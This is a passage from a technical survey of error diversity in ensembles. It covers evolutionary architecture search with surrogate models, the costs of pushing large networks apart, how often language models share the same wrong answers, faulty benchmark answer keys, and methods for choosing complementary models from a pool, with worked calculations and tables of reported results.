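To find the exact distance between two architectures, a program has to train both and compare their errors on validation images. The 2021 program did this for the whole population in every generation. In the 2022 version, a surrogate model estimates the distance from the two lists alone.

To build the surrogate, Cardoso and colleagues trained 3,200 randomly drawn architectures, recorded their errors, and calculated the true distances between pairs. They then fitted a random forest to predict these distances from the architectures. Its estimates can be fairly rough, since the search depends only on which architectures are closer to each other than to the rest.

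A test on CIFAR-10 used ten generations of 30 networks and a final ensemble of 11. The search took 1.4 hours with the surrogate, compared with 13.5 hours without it. The resulting ensembles classified 83.9% of test pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for the older program. Cardoso and colleagues attribute the improvement to the elite archive.

The tenfold speed-up excludes the computing time for the 3,200 sample networks. A batch of 40 took about eight hours, so all 80 batches took roughly 640 hours of computing, spread over a cluster. At a saving of 12 hours per search, a developer would need to run more than fifty small searches to save that much time. The surrogate is easier to justify for the larger search, which could otherwise require training up to 10,000 networks. The same surrogate estimates all six distance measures that Cardoso and colleagues wanted to compare.

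### Six measures of difference

Two of the measures look almost the same. The error-based distance takes the pictures that at least one of two networks gets wrong and gives the share that exactly one gets wrong. The success-based distance is calculated the same way, but with right answers in place of wrong ones.

Suppose networks A and B classify ten pictures. Each is wrong once, on different pictures:

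| Number of pictures | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 8 | 1 |
| A wrong | 1 | 0 |

The error-based distance is 2/2 = 1, the maximum, because they share no errors. The success-based distance is only 2/10 = 0.2, because they share eight correct answers.

Now take networks C and D, which are each right once, on different pictures:

| Number of pictures | D right | D wrong |
|---|---|---|
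| C right | 0 | 1 |
| C wrong | 1 | 8 |

For C and D, the error-based distance falls to 0.2 and the success-based distance rises to 1. A search that uses the success-based distance will therefore rank C and D, which fail together on 80% of pictures, above A and B, which never fail together.

The other measures are the harmonic mean of these two distances, plain disagreement, the cosine distance between the networks' error records (1 when no errors coincide, 0 when all do), and the distance between the architectures' lists, which ignores errors. The table shows their values for the two example pairs and the median accuracy of the ensembles the search produced. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

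| Measure | A and B | C and D | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-based distance | 1.00 | 0.20 | 90.6% | 63.1% | 94.8% |
| Cosine distance of errors | 1.00 | 0.11 | 90.1% | 63.0% | 94.8% |
| Disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 | 86.3% | 63.2% | 90.7% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 84.0% | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| Distance between architectures | – | – | 80.4% | 49.8% | 90.7% |
| Success-based distance | 0.20 | 1.00 | 67.3% | 28.7% | 78.8% |

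On CIFAR-10, the measures that rank the pair A and B above the pair C and D did best, those that rank the two pairs equally did worse, and the one that ranks C and D higher came last. The distance between architectures also did poorly.

CIFAR-100 looks like an exception, since disagreement and the harmonic mean did as well there as the error-based measures. This is probably because the task is hard for such small networks. Two networks can disagree most when each is right about half the time. The best networks in this space are right on about 54% of CIFAR-100 pictures, so rewarding disagreement leads the search towards them. On CIFAR-10 the best networks are right about 86% of the time, so the same reward leads the search away from them.

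### Searching for accuracy alone

The follow-up study by Cardoso, Hart and Pitt (2025), *Improving Novelty Search with a Surrogate Model and Accuracy Objectives*, casts doubt on how much novelty search contributed. It added a second surrogate to predict each network's accuracy, and compared searches that rewarded difference, accuracy, or a mixture of both. The results are for CIFAR-10, with distances scaled so that 0 and 1 are the smallest and largest among the sample pairs used to build the surrogate.

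| What the search rewarded | Average accuracy of a member | Error-based distance between members | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-based distance | 19.5% | 0.20 | 67.3% |
| Success-based distance and local competition on accuracy, equally | 84.4% | 0.58 | 90.7% |
| Error-based distance | 85.5% | 0.57 | 90.6% |
| Accuracy only | 85.9% | 0.57 | 90.9% |

Under the success-based distance, the members were not much better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. The ensemble probably reached 67.3% accuracy because the linear model, unlike a plain majority vote, could learn to rely on the few useful members.

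The search for accuracy alone did as well as the search for different errors, and its members' errors differed just as much. The results on the other two collections were similar. Cardoso and colleagues call this a duality between diversity and accuracy, produced by a process that nobody yet understands, and suggest that designers may not need to trade one for the other.

A simpler explanation is that the error-based distance partly measures accuracy. If two networks have an error correlation of 0.5 and each is wrong on 40% of pictures, their error-based distance is 0.46. If each is wrong on 10%, the distance is 0.62 at the same correlation. A search can therefore increase this distance just by finding more accurate networks.

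The architectures in the final ensembles were also very similar. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the average distance between members' architectures was about 0.02 for both the error-based search and the accuracy search. This makes sense if the surrogate predicts a large distance even for two copies of one good architecture, since copies trained from different starting weights do make somewhat different errors. Nothing would then push the search toward different architectures, and the result would be close to an ordinary deep ensemble, with most of its variety coming from random starting weights.

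The 2022 and 2025 studies do not report how often two finished members failed together, which is the main question for an N-version system. They use joint failures to calculate distances, but the scaled distances cannot be converted back to joint failure rates. The accuracy figures suggest that shared errors were common. Under the error-based search on CIFAR-10, members misclassified 14.5% of pictures on average and the ensemble of forty networks misclassified 9.4%, a reduction of only about a third. By the Tumer and Ghosh formula for averaged outputs, that reduction corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.64. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a perfect classifier would make no errors and that the outputs carry equal weight.

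Cardoso and colleagues also did not compare their ensembles with a single strong network. They kept the networks small to spread the work over many cheap machines. Forty evolved networks together misclassified more than 9% of CIFAR-10 pictures, whereas the individual networks in Shu and colleagues' experiments misclassified less than 3%. All the tests used pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, so they provide no evidence about dataset shift, where Zaidi and colleagues found most of the benefit of varied architectures.

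### The objection from large networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, argue that pushing networks apart helps small networks but usually harms large ones. They trained 574 ensembles, most with four members of the same architecture, and varied how strongly training encouraged or discouraged different predictions. One of their four methods minimises

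average loss of the members − κ × (average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble)

The expression in brackets measures diversity. It is zero when all members make the same prediction and grows as their predictions spread. This is negative correlation learning with a different loss. Setting κ = 0 trains the members separately, and κ = 1 trains the ensemble as one unit. The other methods measure the differences between the members' probabilities in other ways.

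Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Of 134 ensembles of large networks, such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks classified 71.5% of pictures correctly when the networks were trained separately, 71.1% with κ = 0.5 and 70.2% with κ = 0.9. Discouraging diversity harmed 56% of the small-network ensembles but left 74% of the large-network ones as good as before or better. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures that differs slightly from the original CIFAR-10 test set.

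Abe and colleagues attribute this to large networks already being right and confident on most pictures. Suppose two members both give the right label a probability of 0.99. They can differ more only if one becomes less confident. If it drops to 0.7, the average falls to 0.845 and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.17. In regression, a prediction that is too high can cancel one that is too low, but no network can give a label a probability above 1 to offset another network's lower probability.

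Training could limit the damage by spreading the predictions only on pictures that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but that would require knowing in advance where the errors will be. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test pictures on which encouraged ensembles differed most. The explanation also fits the findings that large networks in regression could benefit from encouragement and that classifiers trained to be less confident suffered less from it.

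Jointly trained members can also differ in ways that don't improve their combined prediction. If one regression network adds 5 to every prediction and another subtracts 5, their average does not change, but their measured diversity goes up. Abe and colleagues cite concurrent work by Alan Jeffares and others, who found degenerate solutions under joint training even in regression and with small models.

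### Whether the objection applies to novelty search

Most of this evidence concerns pressure during training, which novelty search does not apply. It chooses architectures and then trains them normally (except those marked for joint training), so no penalty pushes a network away from a right answer. But the ensembles evolved with the success-based distance failed for a related reason. That distance rewards differences on pictures that both networks could have got right, and the search obtained those differences by choosing bad networks.

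In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues assembled more than a thousand ensembles of four from 304 separately trained networks. Some ensembles used one architecture and others used several. When the members were equally good on average, mixed architectures did slightly better, in line with the findings of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues. But the best ensembles consisted of the best networks, even though those networks made very similar predictions. This also held on corrupted pictures and on pictures from a different source. A developer may therefore get more from a budget by training better networks than by searching for unusual ones.

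Accuracy can matter more than independence even when a redundant system is judged by how often its versions fail together. Abe and colleagues measured differences in predicted probabilities and did not report how often members failed together, but a simple calculation illustrates the point. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs, with an error correlation of 0.2, fail together on 2.8% of inputs. Two networks that are each wrong on 3%, with a correlation of 0.6, fail together on only 1.8%. The more accurate pair is safer despite its more correlated errors, as long as inputs in use resemble those in the test.

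The 2025 study by Cardoso and colleagues found no conflict between diversity and accuracy, but this does not answer the objection because the study measures diversity differently. Its error-based distance rises with accuracy, whereas the measure that Abe and colleagues use also counts differences between networks that are both right. The two sets of results can therefore be compatible. Both studies found that good networks make good ensembles, and explicitly rewarding difference did not improve ensembles of the strongest networks tested in either study.

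The stronger reply is that Abe and colleagues make an exception for ensembles whose members learn from different training data, as the caption-trained models of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did. Architecture search cannot produce that kind of difference while every candidate learns from the same labelled pictures. An evolutionary search could look for it if each candidate's description also specified its training data and objective, but evaluating each candidate would then take more computation.

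## Shared errors among existing language models

Architecture search does not change the training data. Companies that develop language models independently choose their own data, architectures and training methods, so comparing their models shows how much models differ when nobody is trying to make them different. Most comparisons use multiple-choice questions, because they make it easy to tell whether two models chose the same wrong answer.

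### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using recorded answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking at random among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%. Every pair of models on the first leaderboard exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on the second.

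The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its same-error agreement when the others stay the same. The last row combines three of the resulting coefficients.

| Characteristic of the pair | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 |

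On the second leaderboard, two accurate models from different companies therefore share more of their wrong answers than two average models from the same company. Some of the architecture effect probably comes from shared weights, since many open models are retrained versions of others. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

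Correlation of this kind makes a large panel much less useful than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled the same 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the same arithmetic as the Tumer and Ghosh formula, the panel was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

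### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on most answers even if their errors have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed probability that the two models choose the same option. If the models give a probability for each option, the calculation multiplies the two probabilities for each option, adds up the products and averages over the questions. The chance level, c_exp, is the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. With n options per question and accuracies a₁ and a₂, it is

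c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

With four options, two models that are 90% accurate agree by chance on 81% of questions, and two models that are 50% accurate agree by chance on 33%. If both pairs actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is 0.46 for the more accurate pair and 0.85 for the less accurate pair. CAPA extends error consistency, the κ that researchers use for vision models, by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

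Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 open models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. κ was higher among more accurate models, including within individual subjects. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their simpler measure.

The chance level is calculated as if a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. If one wrong option is tempting, any two models that choose it will look similar, and better models may be more likely to choose it. *ADAGE* (2026) tested models on proverbs, with some wrong options close in meaning to the right one and others unrelated. The more capable the model, the more often its errors were close options. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, their errors were spread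 about equally across the kinds of wrong option. Some of the rise in κ may therefore come from better models ruling out obviously wrong answers. Kim and colleagues mention the same weakness in both measures.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models without internet access, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. Models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

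The average model answered 75% of the questions correctly. If 15 such models had failed independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed most of the benefit of voting. Unequal accuracy also made the vote less accurate, as it did with Machida's digits. Eleven of the 15 models were less accurate than the vote, and they could outvote the best one.

Two of these figures are less striking than they look. The 87% appears to be the share of erring models that chose the most popular wrong option. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would average 67% on that measure, not 33%. The 98.4% is weak evidence of what the group knows, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

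*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that models are more likely to all fail on the same question when they have no answer options to choose from. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had a panel of five models mark the free answers. Every model failed on 10 of the 79. A redundant system that has to write its own answers therefore can't rely on one of its models guessing the right option.

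### Estimates without answer options

Fermi problems are questions about quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They are not multiple-choice, so there are no wrong options to mislead a model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 of these problems and measured errors in powers of ten.

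Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. Different models also tended to err in the same direction. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Removing this general tendency still left a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 between the models' average errors on each question. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families. Averaging answers from five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's answers separately, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the best single-model average.

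These results support the Colombian finding that adding models does not beat using the best one alone, and tempting answer options cannot explain the result here. However, the models were small and often far off, with only 12% to 34% of their answers in the right order of magnitude. When the true value is surprising, everyone who doesn't know it errs in the same direction, even if they share no false belief.

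The same caution applies to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Actual events settled these questions, so a faulty answer key can't explain the correlations. But two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 70% chance will have the same error whether or not it happens, so the correlations reflect bad luck as well as shared mistakes.

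### Right answers marked wrong

A faulty answer key makes good models appear to fail together. Suppose the key is wrong for 4% of the questions, every model loses the mark on those, and on the rest two models err independently. The measured error correlation then depends on how good the models are:

| True error rate of each model | Measured error correlation |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.43 |
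| 1% | 0.80 |

Faulty answer keys can make errors appear more correlated as models become more capable, even when the models' real errors are independent. Same-error agreement rises too, because on questions with faulty keys both models in a pair usually give the same correct answer, which is scored as an error.

Some apparent errors by the strongest models of 2026 come from faulty questions, reference answers or marking. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 308 apparent model errors on six sets of physics problems, mostly cases where GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists blamed the question or its reference answer in 194 cases, the marking in 95 and the model in 19. In one case, the marking program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. With corrected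 materials, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, rose from 47% to 79%.

When models all choose the same answer and the answer key differs, that is a useful sign that the key is wrong, but it does not prove it. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 8.9% of 1,500 questions about pictures, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and that option differed from the key. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious questions by hand and found independent evidence that the key was wrong in only one. Statistical screening can do better. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flagged questions by the pattern of models' successes and failures, and 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of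 the others.

Marking problems probably also affect some studies of shared errors. Chen reports that all 67 models in its pool failed on 5.2% of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and that the best model solved 83.6%. Yet a vote of four models in Liu (2026), *LLMs as a Jury*, solved 95.6% of the full set, even though Chen's pool included newer and stronger models. On multiple-choice questions, Liu's scores are the ones that seem too low. The vote was right on only 46% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while Chen measured 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four voting models, on a sample from the same test. Liu's finding that all four models agreed on a wrong answer to 14% of these questions therefore deserves little weight.

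Faulty answer keys cannot explain the trend that Goel and colleagues found in 2025. The models they tested made many real errors (Llama-3.1-70B answered only 51% of one set of questions correctly), and at such error rates a few bad keys barely change the correlation. Faulty answer keys also don't explain the Fermi results. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their reference answers as doubtful, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

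### Tempting options, training data and training methods

A shared preference for an option's position or letter could also make wrong answers match. The study of picture questions tested this by shuffling each model's answers between questions, which keeps the model's letter preferences but breaks the link between its answers and the content. The share of joint errors with matching answers fell from 64–74% to 26–27%. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found a letter preference among 24 models, but it came from one small model.

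Shuffling cannot distinguish agreement caused by a tempting wrong option from agreement caused by a belief that two models share. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, come closer by using a different chance level. For each pair among 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question match. An option that tempts every model raises this baseline, so agreement on it no longer counts as similarity between the two. Tempting options explain part of the agreement, but even with this baseline, some pairs shared more wrong answers than others. Similarities in how the two models write partly predicted which pairs did.

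Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of the rest. Large text collections contain many factual errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites evidence that models reproduce them, though later training removes some common misconceptions. Liu inspected science questions on which all four models gave the same wrong answer and found that the models had applied a common convention, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. Models from separate companies could easily learn the same habit from the same textbooks.

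Choosing models from different families removes only a little of the correlation between their errors, which suggests that company-specific data and methods don't cause most shared errors. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. In a pool of 15 models, Chen found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on one mix of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

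Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that models with less correlated errors can still accept nearly as many of the same false claims. They had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn more by measuring a pair's shared errors than by checking who made the models.

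Similar training methods may also contribute. Goel and colleagues found that the trend with capability was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. They also looked at Mamba, which processes text differently from the usual transformer, and concluded that switching to it may not be enough to make errors more diverse. But instruction training involves data as well as method, so the data may explain some of the stronger trend. Developers sometimes train on the outputs of other companies' models, which would pass on errors even between models with no common source text.

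None of these studies isolates the effect of training data. Doing so would require training several language models by the same method, once on texts with little overlap and once on the same text. The closest evidence comes from image models, where Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that changing the data and the objective together lowered error correlation far more than changing the architecture.

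### Whether the trend holds in late 2026

The link between capability and shared errors is well supported for the open models of 2024 and early 2025 but unsettled for the strongest models of late 2026. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by capability rather than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, their measure also counted agreement on right answers, and at their measured accuracies Opus and Gemini had to agree on at least 77% of questions even if they never made the same mistake. Chen's study includes newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and shows that large groups of models still fail together on open-ended problems, but it does not test whether the correlation rises with accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues studied generated programs and found that weak models were the ones that tended to fail together.

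Repeating the 2025 comparison on the same kinds of questions would be inconclusive, because the best models now make so few real errors on many of them that mistakes in the answer keys could account for much of any measured correlation. A fair test needs problems that these models still get wrong, with free-form answers that a program can check, such as code that must pass a thorough set of tests.

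## Selecting complementary models from a pool

Instead of training several models, a developer can choose from the hundreds of language models that companies have already trained. A program can search these for a set whose members fail on different questions. It collects and stores each model's answers once, and can then compare any number of combinations. Chen ran up to 67 models on several test sets for about $270. Thirty-eight models form 501,942 possible sets of five, few enough for a computer to score every one from stored answers.

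Unlike the networks that an architecture search produces, the models in a pool also differ in training data. But their errors typically correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5, and selection cannot help with a question that every model gets wrong.

### Choosing by information

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) first proves that when models answer true-or-false questions and fail independently, the best set of k models is the k most accurate. The proof uses the fact that adding random errors to a good model's answers can reproduce the performance of a worse one. For example, if a model is wrong 20% of the time, flipping a random third of its answers makes it wrong 40% of the time. A set that includes the better model can therefore do at least as well as the same set with the worse model in its place. Selecting for anything other than accuracy makes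 sense only because models' failures are correlated.

For correlated models, Turkmen and colleagues measure what each model adds in bits of information. A question whose answer is equally likely to be true or false holds one bit of uncertainty, and a model that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits of it. If the models' errors do not depend on whether the right answer is "true" or "false", adding model j to a set S removes a further

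I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S)

Y is the right answer, X is models' answers, and E is their error records. I(A; B) is the mutual information of A and B, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The table applies the formula to three possible partners for a model, where the model and each partner are right 80% of the time.

| Partner | Information by itself | Overlap in answers | Link between errors | Bits added |
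|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Fails independently | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Never wrong when the first model is | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

Turkmen and colleagues say that correlated errors can help, because the term for dependence between errors has a plus sign. This is easy to misread, because errors can be dependent even when the models never fail together. In that case, knowing that one model is wrong guarantees that the other is right, so the term is positive. The term is also large for an exact copy, but the overlap in answers cancels it out.

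One selection program starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most information. It was tested on 12 models and 4,183 medical exam questions, each turned into one true and one false statement. When selecting five models, it chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The selected set was wrong on 16.3% of statements, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI.

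An older rule, which ignores the link between models' errors, did worse because it penalises all agreement, even on right answers. After choosing GPT-5-chat, it added two of the weakest models in the pool, which were right only 66% and 67% of the time.

GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of statements in the run for which Turkmen and colleagues list individual accuracies, so adding four more models lowered the error rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. The models also had to answer in one word without reasoning, which is not how people use strong models on hard questions.

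The method combines the selected models' answers using a lookup instead of a majority vote. For each pattern of answers, such as "true, true, false", the program looks up which answer was more often right on labelled questions. Turkmen and colleagues did not test their selected sets with a plain vote. The lookup works badly for large sets. On a second collection of questions, covering 57 subjects, the error rate was 14.1% with six models but about 17% with all thirteen, worse than the best single model's 15%. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns of answers, and the program had only 8,000 labelled statements to learn from.

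### Why adding models stops helping

More labelled questions would not entirely solve the problem. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if every pair of models is equally correlated, the error rate stays above a fixed limit no matter how many models are combined.

They give each model a hidden score on each question:

Tⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) Vⱼ

Model j is wrong if its score falls below a threshold set to match its overall error rate. U is the same for all models and represents how easy the question is, while Vⱼ is separate for each model. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between any two models' scores.

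For any one question U is fixed, so the models fail independently, all with the same probability. This is Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function under another name. With a very large number of models, the majority is right on every question that defeats fewer than half of them and wrong on every question that defeats more than half. The share of questions in the second group is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

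where α is each model's accuracy and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Under these assumptions no other way of combining the answers does better than a majority vote.

Take models that are right 80% of the time, with ρ = 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues measured on the medical questions. Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, dividing by √0.55 gives −1.13, and Φ(−1.13) is about 0.13. These are the error rates of a majority vote:

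| Number of models | Independent failures | ρ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.4% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 12.8% |

Five models achieve nearly two thirds of the possible improvement. Choosing models with a lower ρ helps more than adding further models, since at ρ = 0.4 the limit falls to 9.2%. Turkmen and colleagues measured values of 0.7 to 0.8 within a company's family of models and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. (This ρ is not the error correlation used elsewhere. For models that are right 80% of the time, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.33.)

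The exact limit depends on the bell-curve assumption, which fitted the 12 models on medical questions well. However, Chen found that it underestimates how often large groups fail together. A bell-curve model fitted to every pair predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. Faulty marking could explain this excess. Chen found a similar excess on programming problems marked by running the code, but every model failed on only five of those 63 problems. The fit is good for pairs and gets worse as the pool grows, so the formula is safer for small sets.

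### Comparing how models write

The information method needs questions with known answers from the task at hand, but Tieman and Markou's method doesn't need them. It predicts which models will share wrong answers elsewhere from how similar their writing is when they answer 100 unrelated open-ended prompts.

A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. The one they used predicts each byte (roughly, each character) from those before it, and predictable bytes take little space. If two answers have similar phrasing and structure, compressing them together saves more space. The distance between answers x and y is

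(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

where C(x) is the compressed length of x and C(xy) that of the two texts joined together. Suppose x compresses to 400 bytes and y to 500. If the joined text compresses to 700 bytes, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.60. If it compresses to 850 bytes, the distance is 0.90. Two identical texts have a distance near 0, and two with no patterns in common have a distance near 1.

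Part of this distance reflects only how long the answers are and which characters they contain. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou shuffle the bytes of each answer and measure the distance between the shuffled texts. For each prompt, they fit a straight line across all pairs of models to predict the real distance from the shuffled one. A pair's score is its real distance minus the line's prediction, averaged over the prompts. If the line predicts 0.68 for the answers whose distance is 0.60, they contribute −0.08 to the average. The negative value means that their order and structure are more alike than expected from their length and characters.

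Pairs with a larger uncorrected distance shared slightly more wrong answers, but pairs with a larger corrected score shared fewer.

Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 38 models. They also ran the models five times on ten sets of test questions and measured how much more often than chance each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer. They then compared the ranking of pairs based on the prompt answers with the ranking based on shared wrong answers, holding constant the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their answers to the prompts. The partial correlation averaged −0.216 over the ten test sets, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on every test set but accounts for only about 5% of the variation between pairs.

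The strength of the correlation depends on the compressor and the measure of similarity in meaning. With better measures of meaning, it shrank to −0.128 and −0.106. With gzip, a common compressor that captures less of a text's sequential structure, it was −0.070 and its interval included zero. The correlation stayed stronger with a variant of the score that first subtracts each model's typical distance from all the others, leaving only what is particular to a pair. Tieman and Markou tried this variant with four compressors and three measures of meaning, and all twelve correlations fell between −0.21 and −0.28.

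The strongest correlation, −0.452, was on Humanity's Last Exam, where Ansari and colleagues traced many apparent errors in physics to faulty questions, reference answers or marking. That correlation may therefore partly reflect models agreeing on right answers that were marked wrong.

### Half a million sets of five

Predicting which pairs of models share errors is useful only if it leads to better groups. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 sets of five models by how different their members' writing was and selected the 200 most diverse. This selection used no test answers. Choosing the sets with the best test results from so many would have partly rewarded luck. They compared each selected set with others whose members had similar average accuracy and similar gaps in accuracy. An answer counted as the majority only if at least three of the five models gave it.

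| Outcome per 100 questions | Selected sets | Sets of equal capability |
|---|---|---|
| Right majority answer | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong majority answer | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.1 | 15.7 |

The selected sets of models gave about 10% fewer wrong answers, and fewer on each of the ten test sets. In a related comparison on nine test sets, all five models in a set were wrong together on 0.39 fewer questions per 100. Requiring four matching answers brought no clear extra benefit. The selected sets then gave fewer wrong answers mainly because they answered fewer questions.

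Humanity's Last Exam was the only test set on which right answers fell as well as wrong ones. Per 100 questions, right answers fell by 1.2, wrong answers fell by 4.3, and questions without a majority rose by 5.5. This trade-off suits only a system that can safely decline to answer.

None of this made the vote more accurate than the best model in the set. That model was right on 84.7% of questions, while the majority vote was right on 72.4%. Accepting the most common answer, even without a majority, raised the vote's accuracy to 78.1%.

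The pair comparisons and the votes used the same 38 models and test sets, so the result still needs testing on new models and tasks. Tieman and Markou did not test models that use tools, work as agents or exchange messages.

### Capability in disguise

Models in a set may disagree a lot because they have different kinds of expertise or because a few of them are bad. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) examined how well five common diversity measures distinguish these two cases. Kim tested every set of three models from each of three pools. One pool answered general knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro), another answered questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and the third answered questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs (MuSiQue).

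Voting beat the best member in only 9.95% of the sets on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA and 0.61% on MuSiQue. Yet every set had at least one question on which the best model was wrong and another member was right. As with Machida's digits, the two weaker models outvoted the best model when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong, by a factor of 2.7 to 3.9. When Kim used half of the questions to pick the best model and the other half to compare it with the vote, the vote won more often than before, but still in at most 16% of sets.

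One measure in the audit, the share of questions on which at least one of two models is wrong, almost entirely reflects low accuracy. It equals the sum of the two models' error rates minus their co-failure rate, and its correlation with the average error rate was between 0.967 and 0.991 across the three pools. A search that maximised it would mostly select weak models.

The co-failure rate did better. Kim tested it by comparing sets with similar best and average accuracies, and then by controlling more strictly for the accuracies of all three members. The table shows the correlation between co-failure and the vote's gain over the best member.

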